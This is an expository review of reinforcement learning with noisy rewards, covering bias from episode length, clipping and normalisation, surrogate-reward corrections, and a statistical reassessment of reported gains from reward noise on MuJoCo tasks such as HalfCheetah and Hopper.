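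PPO's value function does not solve the problem, because it learns to predict the noisy returns, which are higher for longer episodes. The half-cheetah is unaffected because its episodes always last 1,000 steps. A language model that receives one reward per response is also unaffected, since the constant is added only once, however long the response is.

Adding a constant to every reward preserves the best policies if all paths from a given state have the same length, but it can change them if the lengths differ (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*). In the paper's example, an agent in a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes avoiding the goal the best policy.

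Experiments on imitation learning, in which the agent learns its reward from demonstrations, confirm that this happens in practice. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents whose learned rewards were always positive failed every task and let each episode run to its time limit. Negative rewards worked well when the only way to end an episode was to complete the task, but they led some agents to stop early in a task that could also end in failure. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes two tests for this bias, one with a reward of +1 at every step and the other with a reward of −1. An agent biased towards ending episodes does badly in the first and well in the second.

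The CartPole experiments of Wang and colleagues show the effect with random flips. A cart has to keep a pole upright, and the true reward is +1 per step for up to 200 steps. The noise changed this to −1 at a set rate. At a rate of 0.7, the average observed reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 per step, so an agent maximizes its total observed reward by letting the pole fall as soon as possible. J is still positive, at 0.3, because there are no false positives. Four of the five algorithms ended with average scores below 20, and the fifth scored 57. With a correction for the noise, the five scores ranged from 87 to 195.

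One way to remove the problem is to make all episodes equally long. For reward models trained on human preferences, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests continuing each episode after its end in a state where the reward is always zero. These known zeros determine the otherwise arbitrary constant. With random flips, the rewards for the added steps must also pass through the noisy checker, because a true zero is still less than the average of 0.2 for each step of wandering. In the example, eight such steps add 1.6 to the path that reaches the goal, bringing its total to 2.6, compared with 2.0 for wandering.

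### How harmless noise becomes biased

Zero-mean noise can also become biased when the learning program processes the reward, for example by clipping it. Programs that learn Atari games often clip each reward to the range from −1 to 1, and Wang and colleagues used only the values −1, 0 and 1. Suppose the true reward is always 0 or 1, a sensor adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the program then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. When the true reward is 0, clipping removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones, so the average becomes 0.04. When it is 1, the average becomes 0.96. Random flips with both error rates at 0.04 would produce the same averages, so clipping also adds the constant that rewards long episodes.

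Clipping can reverse the ranking of two actions if one is noisier than the other. An action worth 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, averages only 0.80 after clipping, so it ranks below a noise-free action worth 0.9.

Many programs normalise rewards by dividing them by a running estimate of their standard deviation, which noise increases. If the noise has the same variance as the true rewards, the true signal ends up 29% smaller than it would be without noise. Smaller rewards give more relative weight to an entropy bonus, as in SAC, or to a KL penalty.

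In GRPO, the division also changes the relative weight of different problems. With both error rates at 0.2, the factor Jσ/σ̃ is 0.60 for a problem that the model solves 50% of the time, 0.41 at 10%, and 0.15 at 1% or 99%. Noise therefore weakens the updates most on problems that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. If improving on one problem makes the model worse at another, this can change what the model learns as well as how fast it learns.

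Q-learning introduces a bias by taking a maximum. After each step, it moves its estimate for the current state and action towards

$$\tilde r_t + \gamma \max_b Q(s_{t+1},b),$$

where b runs over the actions available in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0, and noise gives their estimates independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two averages 0.56. With ten such actions, the largest averages 1.54. The update passes this overestimate on to the previous state, so the agent may seek out states just because their values are uncertain.

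This bias can disappear with enough data. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges to the correct values if its rewards are right on average and their variance is limited. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions and requires the step size to shrink at a suitable rate. Deep reinforcement learning does not meet these conditions, so SAC and TD3 use the lower of two critics' estimates to counter overestimation. PPO and GRPO avoid this bias because they do not take a maximum over actions.

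### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, the learning program can undo the bias of random flips. Wang and colleagues replace each observed reward with a surrogate reward, chosen so that its average equals the true reward. If the true reward is either $r_+$ or $r_-$, the surrogates are

$$\hat r_+=\frac{(1-f_+)\,r_+-f_-\,r_-}{J},\qquad \hat r_-=\frac{(1-f_-)\,r_--f_+\,r_+}{J},$$

where the program uses $\hat r_+$ when it observes $r_+$ and $\hat r_-$ when it observes $r_-$. For rewards of 0 and 1, both formulas reduce to $(\tilde r - f_+)/J$, which subtracts the constant and undoes the scaling.

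With both error rates at 0.2, an observed 1 becomes 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and an observed 0 becomes −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. A right outcome produces an observed 1 in 80% of cases, so its surrogate reward averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. The average for a wrong outcome is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. In the earlier example, the path to the goal is again worth 1 on average, and wandering 0.

The proof that this always works treats the two surrogates as unknowns in two equations:

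$$(1-f_-)\,\hat r_+ + f_-\,\hat r_- = r_+,\qquad f_+\,\hat r_+ + (1-f_+)\,\hat r_- = r_- .$$

The left-hand sides are the average surrogates for a right and a wrong outcome, and the right-hand sides are the true rewards. Solving the equations gives the formulas above. For M reward levels, the equations become $\mathbf{C}\hat{\mathbf{R}}=\mathbf{R}$, where **C** is the confusion matrix and the vectors $\hat{\mathbf{R}}$ and $\mathbf{R}$ list the surrogate and true rewards. The solution is $\hat{\mathbf{R}}=\mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{R}$, which exists if the determinant of **C** (J when there are two levels) is not zero.

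The correction increases the variance. In the example, the surrogate reward of an outcome that always deserves a 1 has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8/0.6² = 0.44, compared with 0.16 for the uncorrected noisy reward and zero for the true one. With both error rates at 0.45, J is 0.1 and the variance reaches about 25. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, Wang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)\le \mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\le \frac{M^2R_{\max}^2}{\det(\mathbf{C})^2}.$$

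They also show that a simplified form of Q-learning, which can sample any state and action at will, needs a number of samples that grows at most in proportion to 1/det(**C**)². This factor is 2.8 for J = 0.6 and 100 for J = 0.1. It agrees with the result for two actions, because flips shrink the gap between right and wrong outcomes to J times its original size, and the number of samples needed depends on the inverse square of the gap. The correction removes the bias but cannot recover the information that the flips destroyed. When Wang and colleagues tried averaging alone on CartPole, it reduced the variance but left the bias, and the agents generally did not find the best policy.

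None of this predicts that training on corrected noisy rewards should work better than training on the true reward. Wang and colleagues saw this in some runs, so the explanation has to come from how learning proceeds during training.

When the error rates are unknown, their method estimates them by majority vote. It takes the most common value among repeated rewards for the same state and action as the true one, and counts how often the others occur. This requires the true reward to be the same every time, because otherwise the method cannot distinguish natural variation from error. The estimates are also wrong if an incorrect value is the most common.

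### Later methods

Surrogate rewards need a limited set of reward levels whose number and range are known in advance, so continuous rewards have to be divided into intervals. The method also treats each state and action separately, although similar ones often have similar rewards. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) relaxes these requirements with a network that predicts how the observed rewards for a transition are distributed over a set of intervals. This second method then shifts each observed reward to the interval with the highest predicted probability. Similar transitions can share information through the network, and the rewards remain continuous.

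The basic version still requires the range and the number of intervals as inputs. A more general version estimates both during training. It trains several networks with different numbers of intervals and compares their prediction losses. The loss rises with the number of intervals until that number matches the structure of the noise, then levels off. Across 48 combinations of task and noise, the new methods had the highest return, or came within 5% of it, in 44, while the best earlier method did so in 11. These tests used the kind of noise the methods assume, and the approach relies on the true interval being the most common one.

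In *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a surrogate reward for language-model training, with separate rates for false positives and false negatives. The surrogate is the observed reward minus a constant, divided by J. As El Mansouri and colleagues point out, standard GRPO would cancel such a correction, because it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Cai, Wang and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. In a test with a small model on school mathematics, accuracy was 75.7% without a correction, 75.4% with the surrogate alone and 77.9% with the adjusted division, compared with 78.4% for clean rewards.

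Their method estimates the error rates from examples with known answers. They set aside 20% of the training problems, make half of the correct answers wrong, and count the checker's mistakes. For the school mathematics set, this gives 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers, enough to estimate J to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence, a relative error of roughly 20% for the two reward models they tested.

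All these corrections assume that errors are random, and a single pair of error rates cannot describe systematic errors. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and others that any agent can be misled if nothing is known about how its rewards are corrupted.

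## What did the Robust-Gymnasium comparison find?

In theory, noisy rewards can help only indirectly, for example when training is short or gets stuck on a mediocre policy. Gu and colleagues' half-cheetah experiment may be an example. Their PPO agents trained on noisy rewards scored 10% and 18% higher in a clean test than those trained on accurate rewards. The result appears only in two charts and a few sentences of an appendix, and the description of the experiment is partly contradictory.

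### The benchmark

Robust-Gymnasium is a collection of more than sixty simulated tasks for testing how well reinforcement learning performs under disturbances. The tasks involve simple walking robots, robot hands, humanoids and teams of agents, among others. Gu and colleagues model each disturbance as a "disruptor", a module that alters one part of the interaction between agent and environment. An observation disruptor changes the state or reward that the agent receives. An action disruptor changes the action before the robot carries it out, and an environment disruptor changes the robot or its surroundings, such as its torso length or the wind strength.

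The changes can be random, or an adversary can choose them. In one adversarial setting, a language model receives the current state and reward and returns a false state. On Ant, a four-legged robot, this lowered PPO's score more than uniform random noise did. The charts for the reward experiment also label the disturbance an "attack", but it was only random, zero-mean Gaussian noise.

According to *Disruptor Modules*, a page of Robust Gymnasium's documentation, users can apply a disturbance at any time during training or testing. The paper's in-training setting applies disturbance during both training and testing, while its "post-training" setting applies it only during testing. Neither setting includes a noise-free test of an agent trained under noise.

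### The reward experiment

Gu and colleagues trained PPO on version 4 of HalfCheetah for 100 epochs of 30,000 steps, or 3 million steps (3,000 episodes) in all. The policy was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. PPO's clipping limit was 20%, the discount factor was 0.99, and the learning rate fell during training. One agent trained on the true reward. Two others trained on rewards with added noise, whose standard deviation was 0.1 for one and apparently 0.15 for the other.

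In the conference version of the paper by Gu and colleagues, the agent trained without noise scored 5,751 points per episode in the test. The agent trained with a noise level of 0.1 scored 6,812, a gain of 1,061 points (18%), and the agent trained at 0.15 scored 6,351, a gain of 600 points (10%). The larger gain is about 1.06 points per step. The penalty for effort never exceeds 0.6 points per step, so saving effort cannot explain the whole gain, and the robot must also have run faster.

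Gu and colleagues conclude that training with disturbances and testing in ideal conditions "may lead to improved reward performance". They do not explain the gain in the reward experiment.

### Which agents did they test?

The chart of these scores is titled "Post-Training Attack on Reward". By the paper's definition, this should mean that an agent trained on clean rewards and encountered noise only in the test. The appendix text also describes the chart as a check on how a trained policy withstands later changes to the reward. According to the caption, however, the agents trained on noisy rewards and were tested without noise.

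The caption is almost certainly right, because noise of 0.1 in the test would typically change a frozen policy's score by only about 3 points, not 1,061. It also fits the paper's conclusion, and Gu and colleagues write that they usually measure robustness by performance in the original environment.

On this reading, the experiment covers three of the four combinations of training and test:

| | Clean reward at test | Noisy reward at test |
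|---|---|---|
| **Clean reward in training** | 5,751 | No result; should be within a few points of 5,751 |
| **Noisy reward in training, 0.1** | 6,812 | Shown as a learning curve |
| **Noisy reward in training, 0.15** | 6,351 | Shown as a learning curve |

The missing combination is the one that "post-training" normally describes. This gap matters little because its result can be predicted arithmetically. The left-hand column contains the comparison needed to assess the claim about noisy training.

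The learning curves appear to come from the same training runs as the bars, so they do not provide a second test of the claim. The software would have allowed a noise-free measurement during noisy training. In the example code for Ant in Robust Gymnasium's *Observation Disruptor*, the environment returns the noisy total as the reward but lists its true components, such as forward speed, separately.

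### How much noise was there?

The caption gives the higher noise level first as 0.5 and then as 0.15. The labels in both charts use 0.15, so 0.5 is probably an error, though it remains in the conference version. The difference matters to anyone repeating the experiment, because noise of 0.5 has about eleven times the variance of noise of 0.15.

A smaller ambiguity is whether the second parameter of the Gaussian noise, 0.1, is its variance or its standard deviation. Gu and colleagues call it the variance in their general description of the benchmark and the standard deviation in the caption. The example code supports the caption, because it passes the number to a Python function that expects a standard deviation. If 0.1 were the variance, the standard deviation would be about 0.32.

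It is also unclear how often the noise occurred, because the paper gives no interval for the reward experiment. Noise was probably added at every step, since the paper's definition of in-training disturbance refers to every time step. However, the software has a setting for the number of steps between disturbances, and the example in Robust Gymnasium's *Quick Start* sets it to 500. With that setting, only two rewards in each half-cheetah episode would be noisy, or about 6,000 in the whole training run, and it is hard to believe that so few would cause an 18% gain.

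Even then the noise was small. Its standard deviation was 0.1, less than 2% of the roughly 5.75 points the clean-trained agent earned per step. The noise could still affect learning, which depends on much smaller differences between actions.

### How strong is the evidence for a gain?

Gu and colleagues used three seeds for single-agent experiments to limit computation, and they used the same three for every agent. The agents therefore start under the same conditions, but their runs still diverge because noisy rewards lead to different updates and then to different behaviour.

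The paper gives neither standard deviations nor individual run scores for this comparison. With three runs in each group, the larger gain would be statistically significant at the 5% level in an ordinary t-test only if the standard deviation within each group were below about 470 points. For the smaller gain, the limit is about 265 points. It is far from certain that the runs were this consistent.

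The two gains are also not independent, because both use the same clean-trained baseline. If its three runs happened to go badly, both gains would look larger than they should. The charts for state and action noise use the same baseline score of 5,751, but the noise in those experiments was present only during testing. State noise of 0.1 reduced the score to 901, and action noise of 0.1 reduced it to 3,790. These drops are so large that an unlucky baseline would not change the conclusion, but it could change the conclusion of the reward experiment.

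Of the two noise-trained agents, the one trained with less noise scored 461 points higher. This difference could also easily be due to chance, and two noise levels with three runs each are too few to show whether a little noise helps and more begins to do harm.

The experiment's settings make two explanations less likely. PPO had no entropy bonus, so noise could not have increased the bonus's weight relative to the reward. Reward normalisation was on, which can let noise shrink the learning signal, but the effect should be tiny here. If the cheetah's rewards had a standard deviation of 1, noise of 0.15 would increase it by only about 1%. Noise could still have affected learning in other ways, for example by making the updates less regular.

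By contrast, Romoff and colleagues found that PPO improved on the same robot at the same noise level when predicted rewards replaced the noisy ones. This suggests that noise of this size can worsen PPO's performance on this task, although their predictor may have changed more than just the noise.

Gu and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to run a larger experiment, but weak evidence that the noise caused the gain. A repeat would need many more seeds, several noise levels, a stated noise interval and longer training for both agents. If the clean-trained agent caught up with more training, the noise would have sped up learning without improving the final policy.

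### Other results in the same paper

Gu and colleagues report in the same part of the appendix that SAC's performance on HalfCheetah fell under disturbance. The disturbance in their chart was noise in the state, at levels of 0.01 and 0.1, so the result does not contradict the gain or give evidence about how SAC responds to noisy rewards.

The multi-agent experiments do test noisy rewards, using a half-cheetah controlled jointly by two agents and two versions of PPO. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), the agents learn using a shared value function, while in independent PPO (IPPO) each agent learns separately. Gu and colleagues added reward noise of 0.2 and 0.3 for MAPPO, and of 0.15 and 0.5 for IPPO. They report that both algorithms did worse under the disturbances. When only some of the agents received noisy rewards, MAPPO's performance dropped less.

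These are in-training results, but the noise in the test is again too small to explain the decline. The experiments, which used five seeds instead of three, are the closest the paper comes to a second test of the gain, and they do not confirm it.

One possible reason is that the noise was larger relative to the reward. The two-agent cheetah scored below 3,000, or less than 3 points per step if the episodes had the usual 1,000 steps. Even the lowest noise level, 0.15, would then be at least 5% of the average reward per step, compared with less than 2% for the single agent at a noise level of 0.1. Learning with two agents is also harder because each must adapt as the other changes. Both sets of results could be correct, but the experiments do not isolate what caused the difference.

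Noise also appeared to help one algorithm in tasks where a robot has to earn reward while keeping a safety cost under a limit, for example by not moving too fast. Gu and colleagues tested two algorithms for such tasks, CRPO and PCRPO, on a two-legged walking robot. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 either to the robot's actions or to the cost that the algorithm observed. CRPO quickly got worse, but PCRPO did better with the noise than without it. Gu and colleagues suggest that suitable disturbances during training "may enhance overall performance".

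Cost noise is similar to reward noise because both corrupt a signal from which the algorithm learns. Action noise is less relevant because it changes what the robot does and which states it reaches. The disturbance also continued during evaluation, so the test does not isolate the effect of training under noise. In these tasks, a higher reward is an improvement only if the cost stays within its limit. The paper plots reward and cost separately, but the text does not discuss whether PCRPO's extra reward came with a higher cost.

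The size of the cost noise makes the result harder to interpret. The noise could have obscured how individual actions affected the cost, but it should seldom have misled either algorithm about whether the robot was within the limit. The limit was 40 per episode, or 0.04 per step, so noise of 0.3 on a single step was more than seven times the limit. But averaging independent errors over the algorithms' listed batch size of 150,000 steps reduces the error in the mean cost to less than 0.001.

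In the appendix, Gu and colleagues report that PCRPO and CRPO both got worse under disturbance. This and the main text's statement about PCRPO can both be true, because the appendix covers noise of 0.3 in the robot's observations, while the main text covers actions and costs. The main text is confusing because it refers readers to the appendix's chart for the action and cost results, but that chart shows PCRPO losing reward under observation noise.

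## Do other experiments in simulated control and games find a gain, and does it survive statistical checks?

Other experiments report gains, some much larger than the 18% Gu and colleagues reported, but most could easily be due to chance. The largest comes from a study that tried 90 noise settings and highlighted the best one. A gain on the one-legged robot Hopper is harder to dismiss, although it relies on a single clean baseline.

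### Raw and corrected rewards

The idea that reward noise can help goes back at least to Wang and colleagues. They trained some agents on raw flipped rewards and others on corrected (surrogate) rewards. Only the agents trained on corrected rewards ever seemed to outperform those trained on the true rewards.

Raw noisy rewards lowered scores. In CartPole, where the maximum is 200, Q-learning averaged 170 at a noise rate of 10%, 135 at 30% and 57 at 70%. PPO's score fell with each increase in the noise rate in all five Atari games in the table. In Phoenix, a shooting game, it fell from 4,609 at 10% to 127 at 70%.

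With corrected rewards, Q-learning scored 182, 161 and 172 at the same three noise rates. In the Atari games, the correction raised PPO's score by an average of 85% at a noise rate of 10% and 81% at 30%. These figures compare training on corrected rewards with training on uncorrected noisy rewards. The tables include no agent trained on true rewards, so the figures are evidence that the correction helps, but they don't show whether noise itself improves performance.

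The claim that corrected rewards can beat true ones is based on CartPole learning curves from ten seeds. At low noise rates, some algorithms learned faster with corrected rewards than with true ones. No agent can score above 200 in this task, so noise could at most help an agent reach that score sooner or more reliably. Training lasted only 10,000 steps, the equivalent of 50 full episodes. The result therefore concerns the speed of early learning in a very easy task.

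Corrected rewards are still noisy. If the noise turns 10% of CartPole's rewards from 1 into −1, the correction replaces each observed 1 with 1.22 and leaves each −1 unchanged. The corrected rewards average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.67. Training on them is therefore much like training with zero-mean noise, which most of the later experiments used.

### The largest early test

Raad Khraishi and Ramin Okhrati ran a much larger test in *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained SAC, TD3 and PPO on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, a humanoid, and Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object. They tried 15 types of noise at six rates, from 1% to 100% of steps or episodes, which gave 90 settings for each algorithm and task. They did about 9,100 training runs of a million steps each, with ten seeds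 for PPO and five each for SAC and TD3. They tested the agents in a separate environment without noise.

Five of the 15 types changed the reward, which gives 30 reward-noise settings. These five types were Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 or 1, uniform noise between −0.001 and 0.001, and random rescaling by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 or between 0.5 and 1.5. The other ten changed the observations or cut episodes short.

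In the best results, PPO's score on Walker2d rose by 89.6%, from 1,806 to 3,425, when the noise rescaled 5% of rewards by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. With uniform reward noise at every step, scores on HalfCheetah rose by 23.7% for SAC and 36.1% for PPO.

But Gaussian reward noise with a standard deviation of 1 on half the steps made PPO worse in all five tasks, by 14.7% on average. Three reward-noise settings also made TD3 worse in all five.

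Khraishi and Okhrati call their results initial evidence and warn that variation between runs makes firm conclusions difficult. They give standard deviations but no significance tests, though their full tables contain enough information to check the gains.

### How large a gain would chance produce?

The best of many averages will usually beat the baseline even if the noise has no effect. The size of this apparent gain depends on the standard error, which measures how far an average of a few runs typically lies from the true mean. PPO's clean baseline on HalfCheetah was 1,686 with a standard deviation of 653 over ten seeds, so its standard error is

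$$\frac{653}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 207 .$$

If none of the 90 settings had any effect, their averages would differ from the true clean mean only by chance. If those averages were also independent and normally distributed with this standard error, the highest would be, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above that mean. This is about 510 points, or 30% of the baseline, compared with the reported gain of 36%. For the 30 reward-noise settings alone, the highest would average about 2.0 standard errors above the mean, or 25% of the baseline.

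The baseline is also an average of only ten runs, so it can be too low or too high by chance. If we account for this, a gain of at least 36% would occur about one time in three with 90 harmless settings, and about one time in five with 30.

These assumptions are only roughly right. Fewer than 90 settings were real candidates, because some were clearly harmful. For example, strong observation noise at every step cut PPO's score by 55% on average. All settings also used the same seed numbers, so their averages may not be fully independent.

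On the other hand, scores varied more between runs with reward noise than between the baseline runs. The typical standard deviation was about 880, which would put the best of 30 harmless settings 34% above the true mean. The scores are also probably not normally distributed. When the ten runs of a setting agreed closely, they averaged about 1,400, so the higher averages must come from a few unusually good runs. This makes a very high average more likely than in the calculation above.

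The HalfCheetah gain is not significant in an ordinary t-test either, which ignores the selection. The difference is 608 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −170 to 1,390.

### The Walker2d gain

The 89.6% gain on Walker2d is larger than we would expect from selection alone. The standard error of that baseline is 382, so if the noise had no effect, the best of 90 settings would beat the true mean by about 52%, and the best of 30 by about 43%. However, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02, well above the 0.0017 threshold set by a standard correction for 30 comparisons.

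The baseline is probably too low. Of the 30 reward-noise settings, 28 beat it, and their average was 2,453. The best setting led the baseline by 1,619 points, because the baseline was 647 points below that average and the best setting was 972 above it. If all 30 settings were equally good, chance alone would put the highest score about 972 points above the average.

The shortfall of 647 points could mean that almost any reward noise helps on Walker2d, or that the ten baseline runs were unlucky. It is 1.7 times the baseline's standard error, which is not very unusual. The published benchmark for the code that Khraishi and Okhrati adapted, CleanRL's *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)*, also suggests bad luck. It gives a noise-free score of 3,050 on Walker2d, and the winning setting is only 12% above that. However, the benchmark is also higher for Hopper, at 2,231 compared with 1,470, so some of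 the gap may come from how the two groups measured performance.

The other tasks are a useful check because an unlucky baseline could make noise look helpful on one task, but this should not happen on every task. The table, calculated from Khraishi and Okhrati's full results, compares PPO's clean score and its standard error with the average and best scores across the 30 reward-noise settings.

| Task | Clean rewards | Average of 30 settings | Best of 30 settings |
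|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,686 ± 207 | 1,753 (+4%) | 2,294 (+36%) |
| Hopper | 1,470 ± 249 | 1,170 (−20%) | 1,878 (+28%) |
| Humanoid | 754 ± 81 | 666 (−12%) | 780 (+3%) |
| Pusher | −57.6 ± 4.5 | −55.2 (+4%) | −47 (+18%) |
| Walker2d | 1,806 ± 382 | 2,453 (+36%) | 3,425 (+90%) |

Over the five tasks, the best settings gained an average of 35%, whereas all the settings together gained 2%. None of the differences in the middle column is larger than 1.7 standard errors of the baseline, so they look like ordinary chance variation in the five baselines.

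The spread among the settings also fits this explanation. If some kinds of reward noise were better than others, the 30 averages should vary more than differences between seeds would cause. On HalfCheetah, the averages have a standard deviation of 247, while seeds alone would give about 277. On Walker2d, the figures are 431 and about 460. There is no sign that any setting was better than the rest, so the two winners should score about 1,750 and 2,450 if rerun with new seeds.

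### Noise too small to matter

Some of the reported effects appear under noise that is almost certainly too small to cause them. When Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 was added to the reward on 5% of steps, SAC did better in all five tasks, by 15.7% on average. TD3 did worse in all five, by 34.3% on average, when the same noise was added on 10% of steps. That noise would typically change the total reward of a 1,000-step episode by 0.01 points. TD3 gained about 3% on average with noise on 5% of steps, so the noise would have to switch from helping to hurting between 5% and 10%.

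Most of TD3's loss comes from Pusher, where it scored −64 with a standard deviation of 78, compared with −30 for the baseline. Four ordinary runs at −29 and one failed run at about −204 would produce these figures. The average loss in the other four tasks was 14%.

Tiny noise can still change an individual run a lot, because small differences in the updates build up over thousands of steps. Even the code that decides whether to add noise could change a run, because it draws a random number at each step, which can change the random numbers that the rest of the program receives. A run with noise of 0.001 is therefore best seen as another clean run with a new seed.

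On this reading, these settings show how lucky each baseline's seeds were. On HalfCheetah, SAC's baseline averaged 9,515 over five seeds. The 12 settings with tiny reward noise averaged 10,914 over 60 runs, and the 12 with tiny observation noise averaged 11,104. At least 28 of the 30 reward-noise settings beat the baseline. CleanRL's *Soft Actor-Critic (SAC)* reports a noise-free score of 10,310 and quotes about 11,250 from Haarnoja and colleagues. The simplest explanation is that the five baseline seeds were unlucky and that SAC normally scores nearly 11,000 on this robot.

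TD3 shows the opposite pattern on the same robot. Its baseline was 10,124, and 29 of the 30 reward-noise settings fell below it, with an average of 9,531. It is hard to see why all kinds of reward noise would help SAC and hurt TD3. A lucky baseline for TD3 and an unlucky one for SAC would explain both results.

The same caution applies to PPO's average drop of 14.7% when half of its rewards had noise with a standard deviation of 1. The same noise gave an average gain of about 10% both when it was added on 20% of steps and when it was added on every step. The theory gives no reason to expect noise to help at 20%, hurt at 50% and help again at 100%.

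A simple count leads to the same conclusion. If reward noise had no effect, each comparison with the baseline would be like a coin toss. About 17 of the 90 combinations of algorithm and reward-noise setting would then improve in at least four of the five tasks, and about three would do worse in all five. The actual numbers were 13 and four.

Khraishi and Okhrati also found early signs that noise can speed up learning. With random rescaling on 1% of steps, SAC on HalfCheetah passed the baseline's final score in less than half the training time. But the baseline's score was probably too low, and the noise did not speed up learning on every task. After 400,000 steps on the humanoid task, SAC scored 2,793 with this noise and 4,420 without it.

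The result can also depend on when training stops. On Hopper, SAC's clean baseline scored 3,230 after 600,000 steps, 2,173 after 800,000 and 2,928 after a million. The agent trained with noise scored 20% lower than the baseline at 600,000 steps but 38% higher at 800,000.

### Hopper in the 2025 tests

The best evidence for a gain comes from Chen and colleagues' tests of the distributional reward critic, which included ordinary PPO for comparison. They trained PPO for two million steps on four simulated robots and scored it by the true reward. The table gives PPO's scores with Gaussian reward noise, averaged over 20 seeds, with standard errors. The paper gives no standard errors for the scores without noise. Reacher is a robot arm that has to reach a target.

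| Task | Clean rewards | Noise of 1.0 | Noise of 1.5 | Noise of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,123 | 2,702 ± 81 | 2,717 ± 109 | 2,679 ± 127 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,621 | 3,097 ± 253 | 2,660 ± 256 | 2,453 ± 217 |
| Walker2d | 2,222 | 2,117 ± 109 | 2,097 ± 169 | 1,933 ± 158 |
| Reacher | −4.9 | −9.2 ± 0.3 | −10.9 ± 0.7 | −10.3 ± 0.5 |

On Hopper, all three noise levels raised the score by 26% to 28%. An unusually low baseline score due to chance is a less convincing explanation here than in the earlier study. In a related test with mild noise, PPO's scores on Hopper had a standard deviation of about 540. If there were 20 clean runs and they varied as much, the gain at a noise level of 1.0 would be about four standard errors. Chance would very rarely produce a gain that large, even with comparisons across four robots and three noise levels.

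But the three gains are not independent, because they are all measured against the same clean baseline. Chen and colleagues also tested their own method and the reward network of Romoff and colleagues. With clean rewards, these methods scored 2,754 and 2,689 on Hopper, so ordinary PPO with clean rewards was the only one of these agents that scored well below 2,700. Perhaps any slight inaccuracy in the reward helps on this robot, whether it comes from noise or from a network's errors. Or something may have gone wrong in the clean PPO runs.

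The earlier study does not settle the question. In its Hopper tests, scores for the 30 reward-noise settings averaged 20% below the clean score. The setting closest to that of Chen and colleagues, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every step, gave a gain of 28%, almost the same as their 27%. But that gain was 409 points with a standard error of about 475, so the agreement is weak evidence that the noise helped. With the same noise on half the steps, the score was 42% below the clean score.

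Chen and colleagues suggest that mild noise helps PPO explore on Hopper, and write that other researchers have consistently observed this, citing Wang and colleagues. However, Wang and colleagues found their gains with corrected rewards and on a different task.

The results on the other robots do not support a general benefit. HalfCheetah's score rose 18% at the lowest noise level, the same percentage as in Gu and colleagues' experiment, but this gain is less than two standard errors and disappeared at higher levels. On Walker2d, PPO scored below the clean baseline at all three levels and in eight further tests with uniform noise, so the large gain that Khraishi and Okhrati reported on that robot did not recur. Reacher's score became about twice as bad, a loss far too large to be due to chance. Its clean score for a whole episode is only −4.9, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every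 step is very large by comparison.

Heavier noise lowered scores on all four robots. In a test that moved 70% of rewards to a wrong interval, PPO's score on HalfCheetah fell from 2,621 to between −99 and 165, depending on the number of intervals. On Hopper it fell to between 1,334 and 1,570, so if noise does help there, it helps only at lower levels.

### What a sound test would need

A sound test needs many more seeds than most of these studies used, because PPO's results on HalfCheetah vary widely from run to run. The standard deviation was 39% of the mean in Khraishi and Okhrati's clean runs, 51% in CleanRL's benchmark, and about 37% in Chen and colleagues' runs with a noise level of 1.0.

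These figures also weaken the result of Gu and colleagues. With three seeds, their larger gain would be significant only if the standard deviation was below about 8% of the clean score. If it was 40%, as in the other studies, the standard error of the gain would be about 1,900 points. Their runs were longer and used different settings, so the scores may have varied less, but the standard deviation was probably still above 8%.

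A common rule gives the number of seeds per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level, when runs have a standard deviation of σ:

$$n \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

PPO's scores on HalfCheetah have a mean of about 1,750 and a standard deviation of 880, so detecting a 10% gain would take about 400 runs with noise and 400 without. OpenAI's *Benchmarks for Spinning Up Implementations* uses ten seeds, which may be enough to show that an algorithm works, but not to measure a gain of this size.

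Researchers should also choose the noise type, noise level and length of training before they see any results. If they want to explore many settings, they can use the first runs to pick the best one, then rerun it and the clean baseline with fresh seeds and report only the new scores. When many settings share a baseline, it needs extra runs because chance error in its score affects every comparison. For 30 settings, it is most efficient to give the baseline about five times as many runs as each setting.

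The result should be an estimate of the gain with a confidence interval, which is more useful than a standard deviation or standard error for each agent. Readers can also easily confuse those two. Khraishi and Okhrati print standard deviations after their scores, while Chen and colleagues print standard errors. With 20 seeds, a standard error is about 4.5 times smaller than the standard deviation of the same scores.

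Checking the Hopper result would take little computing time. If the true gain is 580 points and runs have a standard deviation of 540, the rule gives 14 seeds per group. Chen and colleagues report that one PPO run takes 26 minutes, so 28 runs would take about 12 hours one after another. Even 50 new seeds per group would take less than two days.

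## Could noisy rewards help by widening exploration or by regularising learning?

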